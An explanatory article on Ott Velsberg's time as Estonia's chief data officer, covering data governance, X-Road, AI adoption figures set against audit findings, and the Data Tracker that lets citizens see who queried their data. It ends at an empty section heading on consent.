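# Ott Velsberg on governing data and AI in the public sector

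## Who Ott Velsberg is and how Estonia's digital state works

Ott Velsberg is an Estonian specialist in government information systems. From 2018 until the spring of 2026 he was the Estonian government's chief data officer, the official who coordinates data and AI policy across ministries and agencies. Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, offers nearly all its public services online. During his tenure, its public bodies also adopted AI for work ranging from recommending jobs to the unemployed to drafting briefing notes. Drawing lessons for other governments from that experience, he argues that a government that wants to use AI responsibly must put its data in order, let people see and decide how their data is used, and keep any decision that AI supports explainable and open to challenge.

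He came to the job from research. The OECD's biography page, *Ott Velsberg*, lists a doctorate in informatics from Umeå University in Sweden. His subject was the Internet of Things, meaning physical objects fitted with sensors that send data over a network. The publications on Umeå University's *Ott Velsberg* page include a case study on the ethics of "smart" winter road maintenance. *Exploring smartness in public sector innovation* (Velsberg, Westergren and Jonsson, 2020) examines how public bodies can build services on such devices. In the abstract of his thesis, *In the age of IoT*, he warns that the public sector may play down both the risks of a new technology and the changes an organisation must make to use it. He has since returned to the second point. When Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, an online network for public servants, asked him which challenge in government AI people most misunderstand,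 he answered that they sometimes treat it as a purely technical question and underestimate the work.

His memories of 2018 don't quite agree. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, he recalled a government that was critical of AI. In Plantera's *What it takes to get AI working in government*, the write-up of a podcast from the end of his tenure, he recalled executives who had little interest in data governance (the rules and duties that determine what data exists, who is responsible for it and who may use it) while "everyone wanted those shiny applications". Both accounts may be true of different people. Most organisations at that point had nobody whose job was to look after data.

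### What the chief data officer could order

The post seems to have carried less authority than its title suggests. The best evidence is the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' statute for its Digital State Department (Justiits- ja Digiministeerium, *Digiriigi osakonna põhimäärus*, 2025), which sets out the work of each unit. The AI and data unit leads and coordinates national policy in its field. It drafts strategies, guidelines and methods, monitors progress, starts new projects, advises other bodies and arranges shared data services. Nothing on the list allows it to order another ministry to clean up a register, release a dataset or switch off an AI system. The head of the unit reports to a deputy secretary general, who reports to the ministry's top civil servant. The department does supervise the Centre of Registers and Information Systems and the Information System Authority, within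 legal limits, but it does not supervise the tax authority, the police or the unemployment fund.

The statute covers only the last part of Velsberg's tenure. He told Rutkowska that every public sector organisation also had to write its own data and AI strategy, with an action plan and people responsible for it. But requiring a plan achieves little if nobody can make the organisation carry it out. The Data Tracker, a service on the state portal that shows people which bodies have queried their data, is a fair test of how much Velsberg could compel organisations to do. He told Plantera that most organisations opposed it when he started. In 2026, more than 60 information systems were still only planning to adopt it.

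Velsberg said a government needs both "the stick" and "the carrot", meaning central requirements and real help for the agencies that must meet them. To provide that help, he said, his team would find one interested agency, work there as if they were its own staff, develop and test something, and only then offer it to others. One would expect roughly this approach from an official who can persuade more easily than he can command.

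Velsberg's portfolio belonged to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, where the OECD biography still places him, until it moved to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs on 1 January 2025. That ministry also has an IT law unit that drafts legislation, so the move brought the people who coordinate data policy closer to the people who write the rules on data. This should have helped with a problem Velsberg describes in *AI Won't Transform Government Without Governable Data*, a first-person commentary published by the Tony Blair Institute on 6 May 2026. He lists missing or disputed legal grounds among the obstacles he met most often, along with data held by another institution and journeys through government that nobody has the mandate to fix from end to end. It is hard to tell whether the move sped anything up. The regulation behind the consent service, which lets a person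 authorise the release of government-held data to a third party, passed in March 2026, but he had been working on it since late 2018.

In that commentary, he writes about the post in the past tense. ITAPA's conference page *Ott Velsberg* lists him as Global Lead on Data at the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation that published the commentary and advises governments. The Creative Bureaucracy Festival's event page *Ott Velsberg* (2026) gives his affiliation as Otek OÜ, an Estonian private company, though he could hold both affiliations.

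### A benefit claim, step by step

Estonia's population register, tax records and health records belong to different institutions, and there is no single government database. Much of the digital state consists of arrangements that let these institutions use one another's data. A simplified benefit claim shows how this works.

Suppose a woman in Tartu loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. She signs in to the unemployment fund's website with her digital identity, a set of cryptographic keys that prove who she is. The state issues the keys on a card or a phone, and she unlocks them with a PIN. She can use a second PIN to sign the application, and this signature has the same legal force as one in ink. Her digital identity also contains her personal identification code, which the separate registers use to file her records.

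The fund now needs to know where she lives, when her job ended and what she earned. The population register has her address, and the tax authority has the rest. Under the once-only principle, the state should not ask people again for information it already holds, so the fund should fetch these facts itself.

It does so through X-Road, the secure exchange layer that lets the separate databases query one another. The records stay in those databases, and each institution runs its own gateway. The fund's gateway signs and encrypts a query containing the woman's identification code, then sends it directly to the tax authority's gateway. The software there checks that the tax authority has given the fund access to this kind of data, and the answer comes back the same way. Both gateways log the exchange. The Innovator notes that private companies can use X-Road too.

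When the claim reaches an official, most of the facts are already in it, in a form a computer can process and reliably linked to one person. If the legal conditions are precise enough (a minimum number of months of contributions, no current employment), software can check them without an official's help. The fund could even act on the record of the lost job and offer the benefit before the woman asks. Velsberg treats such unprompted help as one of the main advantages of good data. AI can also be used after the claim. In an interview with Philps (2020), *Q&A with Chief Data Officer of Estonia*, he explained that the unemployment agency already used AI to profile people and recommend jobs or training. When Philps asked whether a robot would choose his job for him, Velsberg said no, because the AI makes a recommendation to an official, who takes the decision.

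Misuse becomes easier for the same reasons. An official who can look up a claimant's earnings in a few seconds can look up a neighbour's just as fast. The gateway checks whether the institution may request this kind of data, but not why a particular employee wants it. Mistakes also spread further. If an employer reports the wrong end date for a job, every agency that reuses the record gets the wrong date, and the claimant may find out only when an agency rejects her claim. An agency that can query many registers can also assemble a picture of a person that no single register contains.

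In the Tony Blair Institute commentary, Velsberg rejects "uncontrolled data sharing" as a solution to fragmented government. He wants data shared only for lawful, stated purposes, with a record of each use. He also told The Innovator that a government must be ready to give an overview of how it uses data, or face "a backlash from society".

European law sets limits on all of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a public body to have a legal basis and a definite purpose for processing personal data, to use only the data needed for that purpose, to keep it accurate and secure, and to give people access to their own data. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU AI Act, whose duties phase in over several years, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including systems that assess whether someone qualifies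 for essential public benefits. A public body that uses such a system must arrange human oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must also tell them that they are dealing with AI, even if the system is not high-risk (Digital Watch, 2026).

### Kratt, Bürokratt and the AI plans

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that a farmer builds from hay and old household tools and brings to life through a bargain with the devil. It does whatever work its master sets, but becomes dangerous when he runs out of tasks. The government adopted the word for practical AI applications. Examples include a program that identifies flood-prone areas in satellite images and one that analyses calls to a government helpline to find out what people are struggling with.

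Bürokratt, a pun on the Estonian word for bureaucrat, is the state's AI assistant for questions about public services. It is based on the idea that people should be able to reach the state through whatever channel suits them. Velsberg, with Rutkowska, compared this to a bank customer who phones about a stolen card but changes a credit limit online. In Thian's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'*, he argues that such assistants should help people find their way through the bureaucracy as well as answer their questions.

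A series of plans supported these projects. The first, for 2019–2021, came out within about a year of Velsberg's arrival. According to a summary on the European Commission's *Estonia* page, it included funding for AI projects, training for managers and civil servants, components that agencies could share, and a chief data officer in every public administration. It also sought to improve data through data stewards in agencies and, from 2021, a competence centre to advise them. In February 2020 Velsberg told Philps that one aim for the year was to carry out 50 AI projects in 25 agencies.

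A second plan covered 2022–2023. Velsberg has said the early strategies were basically action plans for the next two or three years, kept short because AI was changing so quickly. The next action plan, for 2024–2026, sits under a white paper on data and AI for 2024–2030, which also covers companies and society at large. While the white paper was being prepared, he told Rutkowska that its targets for 2030 included AI use by 75% of companies and 75% of public sector organisations, and basic data literacy for 80% of the population. He said in the same interview that the strategy was about value and not just deployment, but the two 75% targets measure adoption, so an agency could help to meet them with a tool that benefits nobody.

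According to a 2026 OECD country note, in May 2026 Estonia approved a new Digital Society Development Plan, which now sets the direction for digital government.

### How good the record of his views is

Velsberg has given many interviews, and most of them are friendly. Rutkowska's was part of a series for the launch of Apolitical's own Government AI Campus. Plantera's podcast was part of a project with European Union support, and he closes by telling other governments what to learn from Estonia. Neither these interviews nor The Innovator's piece quotes a critic. The OECD biography, The Innovator and the Creative Bureaucracy Festival all credit Velsberg, in nearly the same words, with making Estonia a "trendsetter" in data governance and AI, which suggests a common source.

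The figures need similar care, because Velsberg usually speaks for a programme that he ran. ITAPA's *From AI Policy to Public Value* (2026), the page for one of his talks, reports more than 180 AI solutions in government, while The Innovator reports over 200 use cases and Plantera over 220. The differences may reflect growth or different ways of counting. Plantera also reports an annual impact of close to 60 million euros but doesn't explain how it was calculated. Other figures are targets, such as the 97 million euros' worth of work, which Velsberg mentions in the podcast, that the government planned to save over the following two years.

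The May 2026 commentary, written after he left the job, is the fullest statement in his own prose. In it he is franker than in most of the interviews about how slowly things went. But it comes from an organisation that advises governments on these questions, so it is not a neutral source. The academic papers were peer-reviewed, but they concern sensors and public services rather than the AI policy he later ran, and he co-wrote several of them. Ministry documents show what the government committed itself to, which may not be what Velsberg would have written alone. Second-hand press reports are the least reliable, as the story of an Estonian "robot judge" shows.

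His general position, at least, is consistent across these sources. He thinks AI can improve lives in every sector, from healthcare to manufacturing, and that this potential outweighs the risks. His conditions are solid foundations, an understanding of the risks, and a public that knows enough about data to see how the technology affects it. In the commentary he expands the foundations into a list of six, from legal clarity to the capacity to deliver, and calls them non-negotiable. He insists that this is no argument against adopting AI, but he warns that if a government skips the foundations, AI will spread its existing dysfunction faster than it brings reform.

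## Putting data in order and choosing tasks for AI

Velsberg warns that AI can spread a government's dysfunction because it works with the records, permissions, rules and routines an agency already has. An official reading a claimant's file may notice that a date makes no sense, but a program that sorts ten thousand claims overnight will act on that date and on every other error like it. In the Tony Blair Institute commentary, Velsberg describes governments that add a chatbot to a portal or a model to a case-management system without changing anything underneath. He expects them to end up with impressive demonstrations and little institutional change.

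In that commentary, the author identifies himself only as the Estonian government's chief data officer for nearly eight years. This can only be Velsberg. His tenure is that long, and GovInsider's *Estonia’s Chief Data Officer plans an AI-powered government*, an interview from early in his tenure, presents him as the first person to hold the post.

### The six foundations

The commentary pairs each of its six foundations with the failure Velsberg expects where it is missing. The first is legal clarity. Without it, lawyers disagree about whether one agency may reuse another's data, institutions hesitate, and nothing happens. The National Audit Office of Estonia found a similar problem in its *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). It sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries and other large public bodies, and 48 replied. Twenty of the 48 had built AI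 systems, and half of those twenty named legal restrictions as an obstacle. The auditors added that many bodies don't know the data protection rules well enough, which makes them more likely to abandon a project.

Semantic clarity means that a term has one agreed meaning across government. Velsberg writes that automation breaks without it. For example, an unemployment fund may use "unemployed" for people on its register, while a statistician uses it for anyone who has no job and is looking for one. An official who works with both datasets knows the difference, but a program that merges them will miscount people unless someone has written the difference down.

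Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use what they receive. Without it, every new service needs its own negotiation, agreement and technical connection, so coordination fails. X-Road gives Estonia much of this ability, but it can't ensure that agencies interpret data the same way. It can securely deliver a figure labelled "income" to an agency that then mistakes gross pay for net.

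Accountability concerns who must keep the data correct, who grants access and who decides when to delete the data. If nobody has these duties, Velsberg expects data quality to become "everyone's concern and no one's responsibility", and trust in the system to disappear. He also thinks legitimacy collapses without transparency and redress, which let people understand and challenge what the state does with their data. These include a log of each use of a person's data.

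That leaves delivery capacity, meaning the people, money and skills to turn a pilot into a working service. The auditors found that European Union grants pay for most Estonian AI projects, but agencies usually can't spend them on maintaining or upgrading the system afterwards. Many of the systems on the ministry's own list of AI projects had fallen out of use.

If "non-negotiable" means that all six foundations must be in place first, Estonia's history counts against Velsberg's claim. He told GovInsider that no one had "really paid too much attention" to data governance and data quality, yet by 2020 the government had dozens of AI applications running. Some of them needed few of the foundations. The agricultural agency uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their subsidised fields, which saves sending an inspector. This requires good images and a reliable map of the fields,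 but it doesn't require several ministries to agree on what a word means. Offering people unemployment benefit before they apply would require nearly all six. The foundations therefore seem to matter more when a system uses data from more institutions, or when its output affects what a person receives. Velsberg's commentary is compatible with this, since he accepts that the sequence will differ between countries.

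### How a wrong coordinate becomes a wrong decision

As an example, Velsberg told Plantera that to predict where traffic accidents will happen, a government needs correct GPS coordinates, "because otherwise they will point you in the middle of nowhere". He may have had a real project in mind, since AI for Good's *Hits, misses, and lessons learned*, the write-up of a keynote he gave in 2020, mentions Estonian work on predicting road accidents.

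Suppose a database lists the coordinates of every road collision. A model learns from these records which stretches of road are dangerous, and the road authority uses the model's estimates to decide which junction to rebuild. If a typing error moves ten collisions from a junction into a field two kilometres away, the junction looks safer than it is, and the authority spends the money elsewhere. Scattered errors like this mostly make the estimates less precise, but a consistent error can create a pattern that doesn't exist. If a device recorded the police station's position whenever it lost its signal, the model would rate the road outside the police station as dangerous. Testing the model on other records from the same database might not reveal the fault, because those records would contain it too.

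Velsberg used the example to show why agencies should link their data objectives to their business objectives, which he said they often fail to do. No agency can perfect every field in every register, but one that wants to prevent accidents knows to check the coordinates before the spelling of street names.

### From an inventory to a working tool

Velsberg advises agencies to start by taking an inventory of their data. He compared the Estonian government's data to an unsorted box of toys. Everyone knew the toys were inside, but not which were Lego and which were cars. In *Unlocking the Potential of Data and AI*, a set of slides, Velsberg (2023) divided Estonian public-sector IT into three periods. Until the early 2000s, data came from digitising paper documents. From then until the mid-2010s, agencies managed data only to deliver their own services. The idea that data has value outside the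 system that produced it came later. Many registers were therefore created before anyone expected outsiders to use them, which helps explain the disorder.

Once the agency knows what data it has and where the risks lie, it should appoint someone to take ownership of the data. Velsberg calls this person a data steward and compares the role to that of a product owner. The steward keeps an overview of the agency's datasets, looks after their quality and decides who may use them. The steward should also make sure the agency describes its data, so that an outsider can tell what each field means, how complete it is and when it was last updated. When Velsberg spoke to GovInsider, Estonia had hardly anyone with these skills, so he was arranging training for civil servants and wanted Statistics Estonia, the national statistics office, to set common standards. By 2023 his slides listed central guidelines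 on data quality, data description and the tendering of AI projects.

An agency that has put its data in order still has to choose a task. Velsberg writes in the commentary that it should start by asking which public problems need better data, coordination or decisions, rather than where it can add AI, and be ready for the answer to be a change in the law or a simple rule-based program. The auditors found that two bodies had dropped planned AI projects after failed attempts or imprecise results, including cases where ordinary automation was cheaper.

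To find tasks for AI inside government, his team used a satisfaction survey to ask officials which work took the most time and which frustrated them most. This was sensible because any official can name a task that wastes time, whereas ministries told the auditors that few ideas for AI came from staff, many of whom don't know what AI can do. The answers led to tools that draft procurement documents from a description of what an agency wants to buy, and tools that check draft laws for wrong citations and conflicts with EU law. The method's weakness is that it finds only the problems officials have. A staff survey won't reveal that a parent must give the same facts to three agencies, although the commentary treats that kind of problem as the main reason for the whole effort.

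After choosing a task, his team tries the tool in one willing agency before extending it. The agency's specialists have to take part because they know why the data was collected and can tell whether a result is plausible. He told Rutkowska that projects often struggle at this point because people outside IT want quick wins without putting in the work. Keeping the task small limits the losses if it fails. One small project that succeeded, according to AI for Good, began when two regulators merged and ended up with a single email address. Nobody could easily tell who should answer which message, so the agency introduced software that tags each message by topic. A project to detect the topics of books in the national library failed because of intellectual property issues.

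Extending a system to another agency is easier when that agency can reuse finished components, and the state publishes some, such as speech recognition and translation, for anyone to use free of charge. But extension is the last step, and grant money tends to run out at that point.

### What 33,000 hours are worth

Briefing notes also came up in the staff survey. Velsberg told Plantera that officials in two ministries spend over 33,000 hours a year writing them, which he valued at about €700,000. That is roughly €21 an hour, a plausible cost for an official's time. The hours equal a year of full-time work for about 19 people.

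The work now costs €700,000, which is the most a drafting tool could save on this task in these two ministries. To save all of it, the tool would have to write every note by itself, with nobody checking the result. If it instead cut drafting time by 40 per cent, and checking its text for errors took up a quarter of the time gained, the ministries would save 9,900 hours, worth about €210,000, before paying for the tool. They would spend less on salaries only if they employed fewer people. Otherwise, the gain would be whatever the officials did with the free hours, which might be worth more or less than €21 each.

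The bodies that had built AI systems made much the same distinction when the auditors asked about benefits. Nineteen of the 20 named a lighter workload for staff, but only nine named cost savings. Velsberg emphasizes job satisfaction. In his view, experts don't want to spend their days on procurement paperwork, and relief from it makes them more likely to keep using a tool than an order from above would.

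### What the auditors found in the registers

Findings from the National Audit Office of Estonia support Velsberg's assessment of the state of the data. Of the 48 bodies that replied to its questionnaire, 38 rated their data as poor or satisfactory. The questionnaire defined "satisfactory" as good enough for certain AI systems but an obstacle to many projects. Among the 20 bodies that had built AI, 80 per cent named data quality as an obstacle, 65 per cent named funding and 60 per cent named technical knowledge. In the health information system, a typical case, doctors enter much of the patient data as free text, which a computer can't easily compare from one patient to the next.

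These are opinions, and an agency may find it more comfortable to blame its data than its management. The auditors also interviewed Velsberg in July 2024, so their account isn't wholly independent of his. Still, the survey answers came from the agencies, and those with experience of building AI complained about data more than anything else.

The ministry had issued guidelines and organised training, and several bodies had appointed data managers, but the auditors saw no significant progress in data quality. A third of the bodies did nothing to assess or improve it. Thirty-seven of the 48 bodies had no strategy or action plan for AI, although by Velsberg's account every public body had to write one. Plantera, by contrast, writes that data quality and the number of stewards have changed since 2018. Both accounts could be right, because the auditors finished in December 2024 and the podcast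 dates from 2026, but only the auditors give measurements.

Velsberg writes in one place that AI will "scale" a government's dysfunction and in another that it will "expose" it. A system that spreads errors harms people, whereas a pilot that fails because of poor records at least reveals the problem. The findings suggest that Estonia's experience up to the end of 2024 was closer to the second case. Poor data mostly kept projects from being useful, and the auditors knew of no incidents involving AI. They might not have heard of subtler errors, however. Agencies mostly checked their systems after the fact, with 18 relying on user feedback and only four carrying out regular audits.

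### Counting the AI systems

Velsberg's figures suggest a programme that has grown fast, while the auditors' suggest one that has barely left the test stage.

| Date | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI for Good | 4 | AI uses in government |
| 2020 | AI for Good | 47 | Uses in operation, with 38 more in development |
| 2023 | Velsberg | Over 130 | Use cases in more than 60 organisations |
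| 2024 | National Audit Office of Estonia | Over 130 | The ministry's public list, covering 53 organisations |
| 2024 | National Audit Office of Estonia | Fewer than 30 | Systems in active use among the bodies surveyed |
| 2026 | Plantera | Over 220 | Public-sector use cases |

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. The ministry hadn't updated its list for two or three years when the auditors looked at it, and the list still included systems that agencies had abandoned. The auditors surveyed no city governments, though Velsberg's slides include projects in Tallinn and Tartu. The auditors' own numbers are not quite consistent either. The body of their overview gives fewer than 30 systems in active use, while its summary gives about 30 created in total, most of them still in testing.

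The two sides may also disagree about what AI is. Several specialists told the auditors that some entries on the list were not AI, mainly because the systems couldn't learn. This test may be too strict. Under the EU AI Act, whose definition the auditors reproduce, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model that doesn't change after training can still qualify.

More than a year also passed between the end of the auditors' work and Velsberg's podcast, and language models became much more capable in that time, so a real increase is likely. But a count of 220 "use cases" doesn't show how many people rely on them, and Plantera's article doesn't separate working systems from pilots. The government has a form that could make that distinction. *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade Bürokratt*, an official description of the state's AI assistant, has a box for each stage from idea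 to retirement and marks Bürokratt as in use since 2022.

Bürokratt would be one entry in any such count, and it has been an expensive one. By the end of 2024 the state had spent more than €6 million on developing it, and ten public bodies used it. That made it the most widely used AI system developed in Estonia. (A larger figure needs care: the European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem* gives €53 million of EU recovery money, but for two projects together, the other being a new body to run basic IT services for public institutions.)

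Velsberg said in 2020 that the police and border guard received over 30,000 requests a year that were not their responsibility, and that linked chatbots could pass each question to the right agency. This works only if the right agency has joined, so ten users is a low number. The quality of the answers also depends largely on how much work each agency puts into training its own chatbot. An agency that neglects its information will have a poor chatbot even if the shared software is good.

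### Looking for the method behind the euros

The financial claims are harder to check than the counts. The estimate of nearly €60 million a year is unexplained and could include staff time, recovered taxes, avoided inspections or all of them. The €97 million planned over two years is described as "worth of work", which suggests that someone put a price on working hours. At the briefing-note rate of €21 an hour, that would be about 2.3 million hours a year, or nearly seventy times all the briefing-note work in the two ministries. This is possible across a whole public sector, but it would require many tools in heavy daily use, and the auditors had found few of those about fifteen months earlier.

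Two other €60 million figures could be confused with Velsberg's estimate. The first is the spending budgeted in Estonia's AI plan for 2024–2026, about €60 million over three years, of which €12 million goes directly to building AI systems. The second appears in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint audit by the state audit offices of twelve countries, including Estonia. It cites one case of €20.4 million in savings in 2022, with €60 million expected for 2024, but doesn't name the country. Nothing connects this case to Velsberg's estimate.

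A net figure would also require the costs, but the ministry responsible for digital policy has no central view of what public bodies spend on IT, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Information technology investments and costs of public institutions*. The government had also not produced any report on how it had carried out its AI strategies by the time of the 2025 overview.

Estonia is not unusual in this. EUROSAI found that 78 per cent of responding governments reported productivity gains from AI, while 56 per cent had no mechanism for evaluating what their AI projects achieved. Some of the reported gains are therefore probably impressions rather than measurements. The joint audit also supports Velsberg's broader argument. It identifies data as a decisive constraint on expanding AI and finds that governments often have rules for sharing data but lack the working arrangements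 to do it.

The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) reported that AI had not yet brought significant benefits in service quality, speed of decisions or costs in the countries covered, and that Estonian authorities were at a fairly similar level to the others. That is a modest result for a country with a reputation as a trendsetter. It is also dated, because the Estonian survey behind it is from 2024. Neither audit can confirm or refute what Velsberg said about 2026. Checking his claims would require the government to publish the hours each tool saves, the time officials spend checking its output and what it costs to run.

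## Letting people see and decide how their data is used

Once an agency's records are in order and easy to combine, officials and programs consult them more often, without the people concerned noticing. Velsberg thinks the public will accept this only if it can check what the state is doing. In *Estonia’s CDO on becoming AI-powered*, an undated Government Transformation Magazine interview from his time in office, he argued that citizens need "a meaningful role" in shaping how the government uses their data. He also credited Estonia's progress in AI to people's ability to find out when and why the state processes their data.

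The dates don't support that last claim very well. Estonia had dozens of AI applications running by 2020, while the Data Tracker, the main tool for showing people how the state uses their data, still covered only 15 systems in December 2025. Openness may have helped prevent a backlash, but it can't have been a precondition for most projects.

Velsberg complained to Plantera that governments adopt principles and then fail to put them into practice. His example was the GDPR's right of access to one's own data. He said people receive a PDF or a CSV file (a plain table), and "no one can build a meaningful service on top of that". This slightly overstates the problem with CSV files, which almost any program can open. But each organisation arranges its table differently, the data starts to go out of date immediately, and a bank that receives the file from a customer can't be sure the customer hasn't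 edited it. The GDPR also gives people a right to move their data to another provider in a machine-readable form, but that right doesn't cover data a public body processes to carry out its official tasks, which is most of what a government holds.

Estonia's answer consists of two tools, the Data Tracker and the consent service.

### From an official's search to a line on the screen

The Data Tracker has been on the state portal, eesti.ee, since 2017, the year before Velsberg took up his post. It has also been available in the state's phone app since late 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster ERR.

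Each database connected to the tracker keeps its own log of the queries made about a person. The tracker has no central store of this history and fetches entries from the logs when someone asks to see them. The Information System Authority (RIA) runs the tracker. According to its page for agencies, *Data tracker*, RIA supplies a protocol that specifies what to send and in what form, and the owner of each database must build an X-Road service that follows it.

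Suppose an official opens the unemployment benefit claim from the woman in Tartu, and the unemployment fund's system requests her address from the population register over X-Road. The register returns the address and records the time, the requesting body and the purpose in its access log. A month later, she wants to know who has looked at her records, so she signs in to the portal, opens the tracker and selects the population register and perhaps a few other databases. The central application sends each of them a query containing her personal identification code. The population register's tracker service searches the log for that code and returns the matching entries. The application displays the results from all the databases in one view without storing them. She can now see that the unemployment fund consulted the population register about her on a certain day to process a benefit claim.

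If she doesn't understand a line, she can ask the fund about that query. This should save work on both sides, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026), the explanatory memorandum to a bill that would make the tracker compulsory. An agency has up to a month to answer a formal GDPR request, but she can get answers to simple questions from the tracker at once.

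The purpose is the least reliable part of the line. RIA's guidance for agencies, *Soovitusi Andmejälgija rakendamiseks* (2018), gives examples of good and bad explanations and distinguishes static text, dynamic text and text entered by hand. Static text takes the least work, because the agency writes it once for each type of query. Someone who has no business with the agency would notice a line about a benefit claim she never made, but someone with an open claim would struggle to tell if a curious official looked at her record five more times than the work required. Static text also fails if it is as vague as "performance of official duties". Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate has asked for entries in plainer language. Even a clear entry explains only why someone requested the data, not how any algorithm then used it.

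### Why so few databases joined

Joining was voluntary. By late November 2026 the tracker covered 22 of the more than 300 databases that the planned requirement would cover, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*. That is about 7 per cent of the databases, but the tracker probably covers a larger share of lookups, because the 22 include the population register and health data, which officials and doctors consult constantly.

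By then, most of the 60-odd information systems that Velsberg said were planning to adopt the tracker in 2026 had still not connected. If the counts of 15 systems in December 2025 and 22 databases nearly a year later measure the same thing, only seven joined in that time.

The early opposition to the tracker is understandable. An agency had to build and maintain the service itself, and the public could then ask awkward questions about its employees. RIA offered some inducements, including fewer formal requests to answer and an application that lets internal auditors monitor queries.

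Agencies also had a legal reason to hesitate. When the tracker searches an access log, it is itself processing personal data, sometimes including data about third parties. Sepp and colleagues accept that current law is vague about the legal basis for this processing and who is responsible for it, and they think this vagueness has held back adoption. So an agency's lawyer could have objected in good faith. The tracker operated for nine years without much legal clarity, which comes first in Velsberg's list of foundations.

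### From invitation to duty

At the end of November 2025, the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs sent out a proposal to make the tracker compulsory, and other public bodies commented in December. The Data Protection Inspectorate supported it. The finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT) supported the aim but thought the scope too narrow. It wanted the tracker to cover the activity of an institution's own officials as well as queries that arrive over X-Road (*Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele*, 2025).

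By 14 July 2026 the proposal had become a bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026). It would require every database on X-Road to join the tracker, except those that don't contain Estonian personal identification codes and those that exist to carry out an international agreement. The ministry had dropped an earlier exception for cost. A body that relies on an exception would have to notify RIA and give its reasons. The requirement wouldn't apply to systems that hold state secrets, because they don't have to be on X-Road.

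People could read each entry for three years, or for less if the database's own rules set a shorter period. Sepp and colleagues justify the period by the three-year deadline for claiming compensation from the state. But that deadline starts only when the victim learns of the damage, or should have learned of it. So someone who first opens the tracker in the fourth year might still have a claim but would no longer find the entry.

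The bill would also change who sends the entry to the tracker. The Health Insurance Fund (Tervisekassa) currently has the queried database send it, according to the fund's *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026), and other bodies probably do the same. Under the bill, the body that requested the data would send the entry. That body knows best which public task the query served and whether the query must stay secret for now, but it would be reporting on itself. The database that released the data may also send an entry, which would be a useful check, but the bill doesn't require it to.

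When the data goes to a private company, the July text makes the controller of "the database named in" a particular paragraph responsible for supplying the entry, but the paragraph cited is the one that contains this rule. The government's AI tools for checking draft laws are supposed to catch wrong citations like this.

The government approved the bill on 26 November 2026 and sent it to parliament. The bill needs a majority of all members because it also amends laws on court procedure. Under the July text, the duty would start on 1 January 2028. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, now gives the end of 2030 as the final deadline. Each ministry will have a timetable so its agencies can connect during their ordinary IT upgrades. Tähismaa reports an expectation that most databases could join within the next year, up from seven.

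Estonia has already tried compulsion on a smaller scale, with the enforcement register, which gives certain public bodies and bailiffs automated access to data held by banks. People couldn't see in the tracker who had used the register to look into their accounts. In 2025 the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, received a bill that would require everyone who uses the register this way to show their queries in the tracker. The drafters skipped the usual preliminary paper, arguing that protecting fundamental rights was urgent. *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025), a letter sent to Pakosta that August, apparently by the Chancellor of Justice, welcomed the change. It derived a right to know which data the state processes from section 44 of the constitution, and asked that the tracker show queries as fully as possible.

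The deadline was 1 October 2026. The tax authority and the bailiffs met it, but the police and the Internal Security Service didn't finish their software in time. On 22 October the ministry asked the Centre of Registers and Information Systems to close the two agencies' access to the enforcement register without delay, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The ministry had a kind of leverage that Velsberg had mostly lacked, because it could take away something the other bodies wanted.

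### What the tracker catches and what it misses

According to Daily Baltic, Pakosta says the tracker has helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The Data Protection Inspectorate has also dealt with queries in the land and population registers. Sepp and colleagues refer to the inspectorate's notices on land-register queries and on its supervision of the Interior Ministry. These cases don't show how much misuse the tracker misses, because a small number could mean either that officials rarely snoop or that people rarely check the tracker.

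The Inspectorate's head of cooperation, Maarja Kirss, puts more weight on prevention. In *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, she gives Plantera the example of a doctor who opens the medical records of a neighbour who isn't a patient. The neighbour can see this in the tracker and complain to the Inspectorate. The fine is typically no more than €100, and Kirss thinks the deterrent is knowing that the system records each access and that there are consequences.

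This is plausible for a doctor, who has a professional reputation to lose. But the deterrent works only if the database has joined the tracker and the neighbour opens it, recognises the doctor's access as odd and takes the trouble to complain. With a fine this small, an official who thinks any of those steps unlikely has little to fear from the penalty itself.

Some queries are deliberately hidden from the person they concern. If the police look someone up during a criminal investigation, the entry appears only after the restriction ends, so that a suspect isn't warned. The body responsible for the data, not RIA, decides whether to hide an entry, so the person has to trust that body to reveal it later.

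An official who searches inside the agency's own system, without sending anything over X-Road, may also leave no trace in the tracker. RmIT wanted to close this gap, which matters because officials who look people up out of curiosity don't usually need another agency's data. The tracker also doesn't cover data held by private companies. In February 2024 hackers stole the personal data of about 750,000 people, more than half the population, from a pharmacy chain's customer records, and the tracker could not have shown those people anything about the theft.

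An empty screen is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody looked, that the database hasn't joined, or that an investigation is still open. On its page, RIA promises "a complete overview", which agencies can't deliver with 22 databases. Sepp and colleagues more carefully write that the tracker is neither the only channel nor a full overview. A person who believes RIA's version could be falsely reassured, which is arguably worse than knowing there is no tracker. Listing the missing databases beside the results would solve much of this problem.

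### Consent and the bank loan

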